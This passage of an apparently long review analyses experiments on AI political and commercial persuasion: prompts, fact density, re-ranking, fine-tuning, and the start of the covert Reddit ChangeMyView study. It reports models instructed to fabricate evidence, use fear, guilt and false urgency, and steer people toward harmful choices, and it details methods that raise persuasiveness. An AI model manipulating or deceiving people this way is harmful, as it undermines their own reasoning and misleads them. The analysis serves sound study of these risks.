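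Participants also rated how strongly they agreed that they had learned a lot. This measure doesn't depend on how a claim is defined, and its correlation with persuasion across the prompts was higher, at 0.90, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.00. But people whose opinions have just changed may be more inclined to say they learned something. Across all the conditions, including those with persuasion training, the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

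### Models told to argue without facts

If facts help a model persuade, banning them should make it less persuasive. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* on the same day that the British experiments appeared in *Science*. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential, 2025 Canadian federal or 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video adverts typically do.

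Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, also reports that the model lost more than half of its persuasive effect when it had to argue without facts and evidence. This strengthens the case for information, because one team increased persuasion by asking for more facts and the other reduced it by forbidding them, in different countries and with different outcomes.

But besides removing facts, the ban may make the conversation vague or evasive, because a model that can't mention a candidate's record or the likely effects of a policy can offer little except general praise. The experiment therefore shows that much of the effect depends on specific content, but not that a model with 20 facts persuades better than one with 10.

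The size of the drop also helps explain why prompts add so little. Models already use reasons and evidence without being asked, so a prompt that forbids facts can remove more than half of the persuasive effect, while one that asks for more facts added only 27 percent in Britain.

Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that the effects may differ in real political settings. The effects found in the British experiments may also differ there, because participants were paid to talk about politics, and few voters would otherwise choose to spend nine minutes reading a chatbot's statistics about a policy.

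### More claims, fewer of them accurate

Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that persuasion by evidence is a democratic ideal that only works if people have reliable information about many positions. Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy by having a version of GPT-4o with web search score every claim from 0 to 100, and counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. By this standard, 81 percent of all claims were accurate.

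The information prompt lowered accuracy in all four models of the third experiment. In each cell of this table, the first number is the average for the other seven prompts and the second is for the information prompt.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
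| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent while the number of claims tripled. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 10 inaccurate claims per conversation, up from 2, and roughly 17 accurate ones, up from 7.

The prompt may be partly responsible for the loss of accuracy. It asks for specific studies and for facts that the user is unlikely to know, and a model is more likely to get an obscure finding wrong than a familiar one. Anyone arguing for a fixed position also runs out of good evidence eventually, and by the twentieth claim a model may be inventing or distorting figures. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether a prompt that asked for fewer, well-established facts would keep the gain in persuasion without reducing accuracy.

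Telling a model to be truthful doesn't seem to be enough to keep it accurate. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", which they attribute to imbalances in the models' knowledge.

The exact accuracy figures are less certain than the direction of the change. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.84 with those from the human fact-checkers, but all the messages in that check came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Nobody checked the scores in the same way for Grok-3 or GPT-4.5, whose claims may be harder to verify. With the information prompt, 56 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate in the second experiment and 72 percent in the third, but in both experiments its accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower than with the other prompts.

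The table also shows that a prompt's effect depends on the model. The information prompt added 1.9 points for the older GPT-4o and 5.0 for GPT-4.5, a statistically significant difference. It added 3.5 points for the newer GPT-4o, but the difference from the older version fell just short of significance. Grok-3's results are another reason to doubt that persuasiveness depends only on the number of claims. It made the most claims by far, but was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which made 13 fewer. This is possibly because more than half of Grok-3's claims were inaccurate and some users noticed, although there is no direct evidence for this explanation.

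### Does permission to lie help?

A drop in accuracy could be a side effect of making more claims, or the false claims could themselves be persuasive. To separate these possibilities, Hackenburg and colleagues added a ninth prompt in the second experiment. It gave Llama 3.1 405B the role of an unscrupulous canvasser, free to make up evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth. They compared 1,840 conversations using this prompt with 961 using the information prompt on the same model.

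The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points with the fabrication prompt. This prompt was 0.73 points less persuasive than the information prompt, but the difference could be due to chance. The p-value implies a 95 percent interval from about −1.7 to +0.3 points, so a sizeable advantage for the fabrication prompt is unlikely.

Anthropic's experiment lacked this comparison. Deception loses its advantage when compared with a prompt that also asks for evidence, so Anthropic's readers probably responded to facts and figures in general, whether or not they were true.

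The test of lying is weak, however, because inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points, compared with the 16-point drop in accuracy that the information prompt caused in the newer GPT-4o. The fabrication prompt also left out some of the information prompt's tactics, such as answering misconceptions and using analogies, which could have hidden a small benefit from lying. A model that invented most of its evidence might be more or less persuasive.

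A second analysis, across all conditions, also found that those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. David Rand, a co-author of both the *Science* and *Nature* articles, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." But false claims don't seem to reduce the effect much either, so someone who cares only about persuading has little reason to be careful about accuracy.

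### Could a program find a better prompt?

Hackenburg and colleagues took their strategies from earlier research and used the same eight prompts throughout, so other prompts might add more than 2.29 points. Automatic prompt optimization searches for a better prompt instead of relying on a hand-written one. A language model writes many versions of a prompt, a scorer rates the texts each version produces, and the program keeps the best versions and rewrites them for another round.

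Scoring prompts is difficult because the results are noisy. In the first experiment, even with about 3,250 people per prompt, the difference between two prompts had a standard error of 0.40 points. At that noise level, detecting a one-point difference between two versions of a prompt would take about 4,000 people per version. Testing a hundred versions would take 400,000 conversations, several times as many as in all the British experiments combined.

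A large search would therefore almost certainly use a model for most of the scoring, and the weaknesses of model judges described earlier would apply. The winning prompt would still have to beat both the basic prompt and the information prompt in a test on people.

A scorer trained on real changes of opinion might do better than a general-purpose judge. Hackenburg and colleagues built one to re-rank a model's replies, but it chose only among replies written with the same prompt. They think choosing among replies from different prompts would probably work better, because the candidates would vary more. The software could then switch between evidence and stories whenever the scorer predicted a larger effect on the person in the conversation.

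## Telling a model to manipulate, compared with giving it only a goal

Most of the prompts in the British experiments described methods that an honest canvasser might use. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared a structured prompt that told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as stirring up fear or guilt, with a prompt that gave it a goal and left the method open. They gave both prompts to the same unmodified model, Gemini 3 Pro, and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India took part.

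Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that gets around people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and evidence they can weigh for themselves.

### Two prompts and a set of cards

The nine experiments covered policy, finance and health once in each of three countries. In the policy experiments, people considered a national issue, such as high-speed rail in the UK or work requirements for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and the other less likely to cause side effects. The funds and supplements were fictional.

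The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

- *Tactics prompt*: the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to oppose the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- *Goal-only prompt*: the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The prompt also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the person.
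- *Cards*: people read short arguments on flip cards and had no contact with an AI.

The goal-only prompt is close to a basic prompt and the tactics prompt is a structured one, so the experiments fill the top row of the four-cell table. But the prompts also differ in that only one forbade deception. The cards favoured one side, so comparing the model with them shows how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading material. Most of the British control groups, by contrast, had chatted about everyday subjects.

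People rated their opinion or preference from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation or the cards. For those who started neutral or on the model's side, Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. For those who started on the other side, they counted a flip if the rating crossed the midpoint.

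They also measured behaviour. People could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus payment to a campaign group. In finance, people could ask to see an adviser or invest bonus money, and in health, they could ask to see an adviser or give up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The finance and health offers concerned whatever the person had finally chosen, so accepting one shows commitment to that choice more than agreement with the model.

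### How often the model used the tactics

Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an outside group, making people doubt the information around them, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A language model judged whether each reply in the policy conversations contained any of them. The team had checked this judge only on policy texts, so they didn't count tactics in the finance or health conversations.

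At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of replies with the tactics prompt, compared with 8.8 percent with the goal-only prompt. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common tactics. Each figure comes from almost 1,200 conversations with at least five replies each, so the sampling error is probably below 3 points.

Errors by the judge are a bigger concern. Its labels matched experts' labels 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but matched ordinary readers' labels only 57 percent of the time on a harder set full of borderline cases. Experts who relabelled a few of the hard cases agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance, and even less with the ordinary readers. Since the same judge scored both prompts, the difference between the prompts' percentages is more trustworthy than either percentage alone.

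A goal alone seems to make the tactics much more common. In policy conversations where another model played the user, 1.9 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's replies contained a tactic when it was only supposed to help the user decide. The figure rose to 22.3 percent with the goal-only prompt and 64.5 percent with the tactics prompt.

Refusals probably don't explain why most replies to real people contained no tactic. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of their persuasion requests, though they used no tricks to get around its safeguards. However, a model that complies with requests to argue for a position may still refuse to frighten someone.

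### How far people moved

The table shows the percentage of people with each outcome. The last column gives the tactics result minus the goal-only result. Its 95 percent intervals are calculated from the published counts and are not adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal-only prompt | Tactics prompt | Difference between prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | +1.1 (−4.2 to 6.4) |
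| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | +3.4 (−2.7 to 9.5) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | +1.6 (−2.4 to 5.5) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | +0.1 (−2.8 to 2.9) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | +7.4 (1.9 to 12.8) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | +2.8 (−3.1 to 8.8) |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | +0.5 (−2.8 to 3.7) |
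| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | +2.4 (−1.6 to 6.4) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | +8.7 (3.0 to 14.4) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | +14.4 (8.2 to 20.6) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | +0.3 (−3.2 to 3.8) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | +1.1 (−1.5 to 3.7) |

In policy and finance, the goal-only prompt's advantage over the cards in changing beliefs was 77 to 91 percent as large as the tactics prompt's. In Britain, the one-sentence prompt had 79 percent of the best prompt's effect. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the cards also persuaded some people, but both suggest that a capable model with a goal needs little further instruction.

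Akbulut and colleagues report the comparison with the cards as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. For flipped beliefs, the ratios were:

| Subject | Goal-only prompt (95% interval) | Tactics prompt (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
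| Finance | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Health | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |

On health, the model with the goal-only prompt did no better than the cards at flipping beliefs and significantly worse at strengthening them. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. People also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its prompt.

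Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while results in the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. On policy and health, participants in India strengthened their beliefs less often but were more likely to take the actions on offer. Participants in the US strengthened their policy beliefs and donated more often than those in the UK did.

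These comparisons combine all three conditions, including the cards, so they show how readily people in each country changed their minds or acted, which may have little to do with how much the model influenced them. The policies also differed by country, and the funds on offer were different in India, which makes it harder to attribute the differences to the people.

### Could the experiments detect a modest difference?

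Only three of the 12 differences between the prompts were statistically significant: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both belief measures in health. Akbulut and colleagues emphasise that the prompts often produced similar results. But the ten thousand participants were split across three subjects, three conditions and two starting positions, so each belief result compares groups of about 500 to 700 people. Groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of 8 or 9 percentage points but could miss smaller ones. For the behaviours, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 4 to 6 points.

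These comparisons would probably have missed a gain as large as that from the information prompt in Britain. If opinions vary as much as in the tram example, a gain of 2.29 points on a 100-point scale would move less than an additional 4 percent of people past a threshold near the middle. Detecting a 4-percentage-point difference would take roughly four times as many people as these comparisons had. Comparing average ratings would probably have been more sensitive, because counting only people who pass a threshold treats someone who moves from 5 to 45 the same as someone who doesn't move at all.

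The tactics prompt probably did change somewhat more beliefs, at least in finance and health. All six belief results favour it, and they come from separate groups of people. The average difference, giving more weight to the more precise results, is 6.1 points (95% interval 3.7 to 8.4). It is 2.1 points in policy (−1.9 to 6.1), 5.3 in finance (1.3 to 9.3) and 11.3 in health (7.1 to 15.5).

The tactics may not have caused this, because the goal-only prompt also forbade deception. That ban could matter most in health, where a model that can't invent anything about a fictional supplement has little to add to the description people have already read. People rated the model's knowledge of health at 2.78 out of 5 with the goal-only prompt and 3.32 with the tactics prompt. In policy, where real arguments were plentiful, the ratings were almost equal, at 4.32 and 4.36. A third prompt, with a goal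 but neither tactics nor a ban, would have separated the effect of the tactics from that of the ban.

An earlier experiment came closer to isolating the effect of manipulation tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed purchases or emotional problems with GPT-4o and rated four options, one that was best for them and three that were harmful. A neutral version of the model tried to help. A second version had a hidden goal of steering people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same goal and instructions plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

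People switched to a harmful option in 61.4 percent of financial decisions when the model had only the hidden goal, 59.6 percent when it also had the list, and 28.3 percent with the neutral version. For emotional problems, the rates were 42.3, 41.5 and 12.8 percent, respectively. The abstract instead gives financial figures of 62.3 percent for the goal alone and 35.8 percent for the neutral version.

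The list of strategies made no visible difference. But each version had only about 40 people per subject, who made three decisions each, so even a 15-point difference could easily have gone undetected. Even without the list, the prompt included instructions to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities, as well as a points system that rewarded harmful choices. These may have made the list unnecessary for GPT-4o.

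Explicit tactics may also be easier to notice. In Sabour and colleagues' financial conversations, 13.2 percent of people mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the model had only the goal, and 28.9 percent did when it also had the list of tactics, a difference of only about six people. In the much larger policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, people rated the model slightly less balanced with the tactics prompt (3.50 out of 5, against 3.70 without it) but just as helpful.

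Neither experiment supports a general rule that more detailed prompts persuade better. Telling a model to manipulate may add little to its persuasiveness when it already has good arguments and more when it has few, though nobody has tested this directly.

### Why counting tactics doesn't measure success

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates does not consistently predict how well the manipulation works. In the policy experiments, the tactics prompt more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative tactics, while the share of people whose beliefs changed rose by about 2 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that the model gave ordinary arguments with both prompts, and these may have caused most of the belief changes. The belief measures count every change of mind, whatever caused it, so they can't be used to separate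 the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary arguments.

This conclusion depends heavily on the policy experiments, the only ones in which the team counted tactics. All three significant differences between the prompts appeared in finance and health. If the tactics prompt also made manipulation much more common in those subjects, frequency and success rose together there.

In policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it cast doubt on the information around them or maligned a group. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. These results don't show which tactics work, because the researchers didn't assign tactics at random. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when someone kept disagreeing, which would make those appeals look ineffective even if they helped a little.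 King (2026) also cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these controlled experiments doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) similarly found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but found no significant difference in how far the two models changed people's beliefs or behaviour. With 610 participants, though, the test could have missed a small or moderate difference.

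*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. In this study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The researchers scored every conversation with existing tools for detecting manipulation, deception or unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated only weakly (0.14).

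Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final rating. The predicted changes correlated with the actual ones at 0.38 to 0.46, much higher than for any of the detection tools. But the models were also given each person's starting rating, which limits how far that person can move, so part of this success may have come from the starting rating rather than the conversation.

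## Persuasion training tested in the same British experiments

In their second and third experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested re-ranking, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on successful conversations, and the two together. For re-ranking, they trained a model on measured changes of opinion to predict how far a conversation would move someone, and used its predictions to choose each reply.

### Two methods under one name

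The full comparison used two open-weight models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The researchers had already trained both for general conversation themselves, using 100,000 example conversations. They left refusals out of these examples, so the models probably refused very little.

The examples for SFT came from the first experiment. The researchers discarded conversations with the six weakest models, which had persuaded people less on average than a 200-word message by GPT-4o. They then predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue, how much they cared about it and their personal characteristics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the participant's final opinion was furthest above the prediction. This left 10,302 conversations, and they used 9,270 for training and the rest for testing. Both Llama models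 went through the training set three times.

For re-ranking, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o as the scorer on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, using OpenAI's training service. They cut each conversation off after every turn, so that the scorer learned to predict the final change of opinion from an unfinished conversation. It also learned to predict what the person would write next, whether they would give the latest message a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks were meant to stop the scorer from memorising quirks of its training data. During the experiments, it chose from 12 candidate replies at each turn, or 20 in the third experiment.

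Hackenburg and colleagues call both methods "post-training", but only SFT changed the weights of the model that talked to people. So when the article reports that post-training made models more persuasive, the result may have nothing to do with fine-tuning that model.

### Re-ranking helped and SFT barely did

The table shows each version's persuasive effect in points, compared with the control group. About 3,200 people talked with each version of the larger model and 1,600 with each version of the smaller one.

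| Model | No persuasion training | SFT | Re-ranking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |

Across the two models, re-ranking added 2.32 points (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75). SFT added 0.26, which could be due to chance (−0.17 to 0.69). The interaction between them was −0.26 (−1.11 to 0.60), which gives no evidence that either method made the other more or less useful but does not rule out a modest overlap in their effects.

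Re-ranking increased the persuasiveness of commercial models much less. In the second experiment, its average effect on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 was close to zero (−0.08 points). In the third, it added 0.80 points on average, with the largest gains for GPT-4.5 (1.27) and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o (0.98). The average of the two experiments, weighted by precision, is 0.63 points.

The larger number of candidates in the third experiment probably doesn't explain the better result. If candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 averages 1.87, only 15 percent more. The second experiment's result is also imprecise enough that the true gain could be 0.80.

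The spread of the candidates matters more, because halving their standard deviation halves the advantage of the best one. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less because their developers' training makes their replies more alike. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 405B took about as much computing power to train as GPT-4o is estimated to have taken, yet re-ranking added 2.12 points for Llama and almost nothing for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

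Personal information was more useful for re-ranking than for SFT. In half the conversations, the system had details such as the participant's age, party and reasons for their opinion. These details added 0.89 points for the Llama models with re-ranking and 0.02 for those with SFT alone, though both estimates have margins of error above 0.8 points.

With re-ranking, the 8B model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 in the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on large commercial models. But a fine-tuned GPT-4o running on OpenAI's servers chose each of the 8B model's replies, and it had been trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone with enough data could train an open-weight scorer instead, but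 these experiments don't show how well that would work.

### Why SFT may have added so little

The SFT estimate of 0.26 points combines the effect of SFT with the effect of removing the persuasion strategies, because the software assigned the eight prompts at random only to models without SFT. None of the 9,577 conversations with SFT models had a persuasion strategy in the prompt, so these models apparently received only the common instructions to argue for a position. The re-ranking estimate doesn't have this problem.

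In the second experiment, the eight prompts were on average 0.46 points more persuasive than the basic prompt alone. If the common instructions worked about as well as the basic prompt, the corrected estimate for SFT is a gain of roughly 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.7 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8. That would still be less than the 2.05 points the information prompt added in the same experiment. The re-ranking estimate needs no such correction, because the models it compares either had the same mix of prompts or all had no strategy.

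The way the researchers chose the training conversations may also have limited the gain. Someone's opinion can rise a lot because the model argued well, because the person was easy to persuade, or because they answered carelessly the first time. In the first experiment, final opinions adjusted for initial opinions had a standard deviation of about 16 points, while the best and worst prompts differed by only about 3 points.

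To see how much this matters, suppose that the true quality of the conversations had a standard deviation of 2 points. The top quarter of a normal distribution averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the top quarter by results would improve average quality by only

1.27 × 2² / 16 ≈ 0.3 points

Most of the conversations would be selected because of the participant, so the model would learn to imitate fairly ordinary arguments. The scorer learned from the same noisy results, but it had about six times as many conversations, including failures, and could learn what separated failures from successes.

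SFT could still help a weak model by training it to imitate a stronger one. The 8B model gained 0.79 points and the 405B model 0.17, as one would expect if the smaller model had more to learn from examples by GPT-4o and other large models. But the margin of error on the smaller model's gain is about 1 point, so the pattern may be due to chance.

The researchers used SFT only on the Llama models and describe it as infeasible for many commercial models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to build the scorer but never tested a fine-tuned GPT-4o as the persuader. The SFT result thus covers one dataset and two models, and different examples or a different training method might do better.

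### Comparing training with the information prompt

The third experiment compared the information prompt and re-ranking on the same four commercial models. The information prompt added 2.81 points over the basic prompt, and re-ranking added 0.80. The average effects of re-ranking an open model and using the information prompt were similar, at 2.32 and 2.29 points, but they are less comparable because they cover different sets of models. The re-ranking average covers two Llama models, while the information prompt average covers all three experiments, including the commercial models.

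Anyone with a commercial chatbot would therefore gain more from the prompt, which also costs almost nothing. Re-ranking might be worth the extra training and computing power for someone running a lightly trained open model, since it helped about as much as the best prompt.

It is unclear whether the gains from prompting and re-ranking add up, because Hackenburg and colleagues don't report whether re-ranking added more with some prompts than with others. The re-ranking gain is an average over eight prompts, so it was at least not confined to models with a basic prompt. The gains could overlap if the scorer mostly picked replies full of evidence, which the information prompt already produces. Since the software assigned the prompts at random both with and without re-ranking, researchers could test this with the existing data.

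The data can't show whether SFT changes how much a model benefits from a better prompt, because the SFT models were never tested with structured prompts. The experiment does compare SFT with and without re-ranking, but that comparison doesn't measure the effect of a better prompt.

The number of claims also explains only a small part of the gain from re-ranking. Re-ranking led the Llama models to make 1.15 more fact-checkable claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the rate found across the eight prompts, these extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The scorer must also have been selecting for something else, perhaps the relevance of a claim or how well a reply answered the person's objection.

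### Where the 51 percent comes from

The abstract of the article says that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent and prompting by as much as 27 percent. It is easy to read this as showing that fine-tuning is about twice as effective as prompting. Hackenburg and colleagues don't spell out the calculation behind the first number, but it matches the effect of re-ranking on the smaller Llama model:

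(8.97 − 5.93) / 5.93 = 0.51

The 51 percent is therefore a result for re-ranking, not for fine-tuning the persuader. It also has a different baseline from the 27 percent:

| Comparison | Effect before | Effect after | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 8.97 | 3.04 | 51% |
| Re-ranking, Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 9.76 | 2.12 | 28% |
| Re-ranking, commercial models | 9.8 | 10.4 | 0.63 | 6% |
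| Information prompt, all experiments | 8.34 | 10.60 | 2.26 | 27% |

The first row is the best result for any single model, and that model was the least persuasive of those tested with re-ranking. Its gain of 3.04 points is large relative to its baseline of 5.93, but would be only 36 percent of the information prompt's baseline of 8.34. The 27 percent is an average over many models, some of which gained much more than others.

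Comparing the best single-model result for each method would be fairer. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 moved people 15.5 points with the information prompt and an average of 10.5 points with the other seven prompts, a relative gain of 48 percent. The basic prompt was somewhat better than the average of those seven in that experiment, so the gain over the basic prompt was probably nearer 40 percent, or about 4.5 points. By this comparison, re-ranking has the larger relative gain and the information prompt has the larger gain in points.

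### Two releases of GPT-4o

The largest difference that Hackenburg and colleagues attribute to training was between two releases of GPT-4o, and came from its developer's training. In the third experiment, the March 2025 release was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release, counting conversations with re-ranking. Without those conversations, the effect was 11.76 points for the March release and 8.62 for the August release, a difference of 3.15 points after adjustment for initial opinions, or about 37 percent. The August release scored between 8.4 and 8.6 points in all three experiments, so the gap isn't due to an unusually low score for that release.

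Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two releases as equal in size and conclude that the difference comes from OpenAI's later rounds of training. That is plausible, but the size of GPT-4o is not public, so their figure is an outside estimate. If OpenAI also changed the model in other ways between the releases, those changes may explain some of the gap. The comparison also does not show that OpenAI was trying to make the model persuasive, because training a model to give fuller, more detailed answers could have the same effect. Even without the information prompt, the newer release made about three times as many claims as the older one.

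Making a model bigger seems to be a slower way to achieve such a gain. Across all the models without persuasion training, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for the first round of training was associated with a 1.59-point increase in persuasion. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add 3.19 points. Among models trained by commercial developers, the relationship was much weaker and could be zero (0.32 points, interval −1.18 to 1.85). GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are thought to be considerably larger than GPT-4o, but both were less persuasive than GPT-4o's newer release.

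This comparison is a reason not to generalise from the small effect of SFT. If the releases differ only in their training, changing a model's weights can increase its persuasiveness more than the best of the eight prompts does, though OpenAI had far more data and computing power than most people who fine-tune a model. A user can also gain about 3 points by switching releases, without designing a prompt or training a model.

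### Training and accuracy

Re-ranking reduced the share of the Llama models' claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points, a small loss compared with the 5 to 28 points lost with the information prompt in the third experiment. The scorer was trained to predict how people would react, not to check facts, so its training didn't directly favor true claims over false ones. Re-ranking had no significant effect on the commercial models' accuracy in either experiment, even though it made them more persuasive in the third.

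The newer GPT-4o had a much larger loss of accuracy. Without re-ranking, 76 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 89 percent for the older release.

SFT instead increased the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points. It also increased the number of claims slightly, by 0.42 per conversation, so making more claims need not make a model less accurate. Accuracy may have risen because many of the training conversations came from GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 85 percent of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 74 percent for the 405B Llama model and 69 percent for the 8B one. A Llama model could learn to make safer claims by imitating GPT-4o, even though it wouldn't gain GPT-4o's knowledge.

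The missing prompts probably explain part of this improvement too. The information prompt lowers accuracy, and an eighth of the conversations without SFT used it, but none with SFT did. If it reduced the Llama models' accuracy by 10 points, its absence would account for a little over 1 of the 4.89 points. Other strategies could also have reduced accuracy, such as the storytelling prompt, which can lead the model to invent people. SFT therefore probably improves accuracy, but by less than the published figure.

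### The best combination of model, prompt and training

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a system could be if its operator chose the best option for every factor they tested. Picking the combination with the highest score would overestimate this, because some of the hundreds of combinations score well by luck.

To avoid this, the researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They used it to predict the average change of opinion for each combination of experiment, model, prompt, training and personalisation. The prediction for each conversation came only from trees fitted to other conversations, so an unusually large change that happened by chance could not raise that conversation's own prediction. The researchers then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how much the participants' opinions had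 actually changed.

The persuasive effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, 69 percent higher than the average of 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2 on average. (The first figure is 26.5 in the July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues.) The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent on average. Multiplying these averages gives about 7 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about 1 on average.

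A prompt and a good choice of model were enough to produce most of this effect. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o each moved people about 15.4 or 15.5 points with the information prompt, and only about half of those conversations used re-ranking. The best combination moved people about 0.4 points more, but that estimate comes from only 500 conversations and has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Re-ranking and personalisation might therefore have added somewhat more than 0.4 points, or nothing.

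The 15.9 points are also not necessarily an upper limit for prompting and fine-tuning together. The researchers applied SFT only to the Llama models, whose best version reached 9.93 points, so probably few or none of the 500 selected conversations had a fine-tuned persuader. They did not test a strong commercial model with both persuasion fine-tuning and the information prompt.

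## Prompted and fine-tuned comments on Reddit's ChangeMyView

Researchers at the University of Zurich did fine-tune a strong commercial model, GPT-4o, and compared it with prompted models on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they secretly posted AI-written comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The prompted models succeeded almost twice as often as the fine-tuned one. After a public outcry the researchers withheld the full study, so the results come from a short anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*

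### How the experiment worked

ChangeMyView has almost four million users. Someone posts an opinion, and every direct reply must challenge at least part of it. If a comment makes the original poster reconsider, the poster awards it a delta (∆).

Posters award a delta when a comment shifts their own view, so deltas measure attitude change more directly than ratings of persuasiveness do. But a delta doesn't show how far the view shifted or whether the change lasted. Some posters may also give deltas out of courtesy, or change their minds without giving one.

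The researchers first used a model to filter out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. They then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar:

- *Generic*: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all unmodified, received only the title and text of the post.
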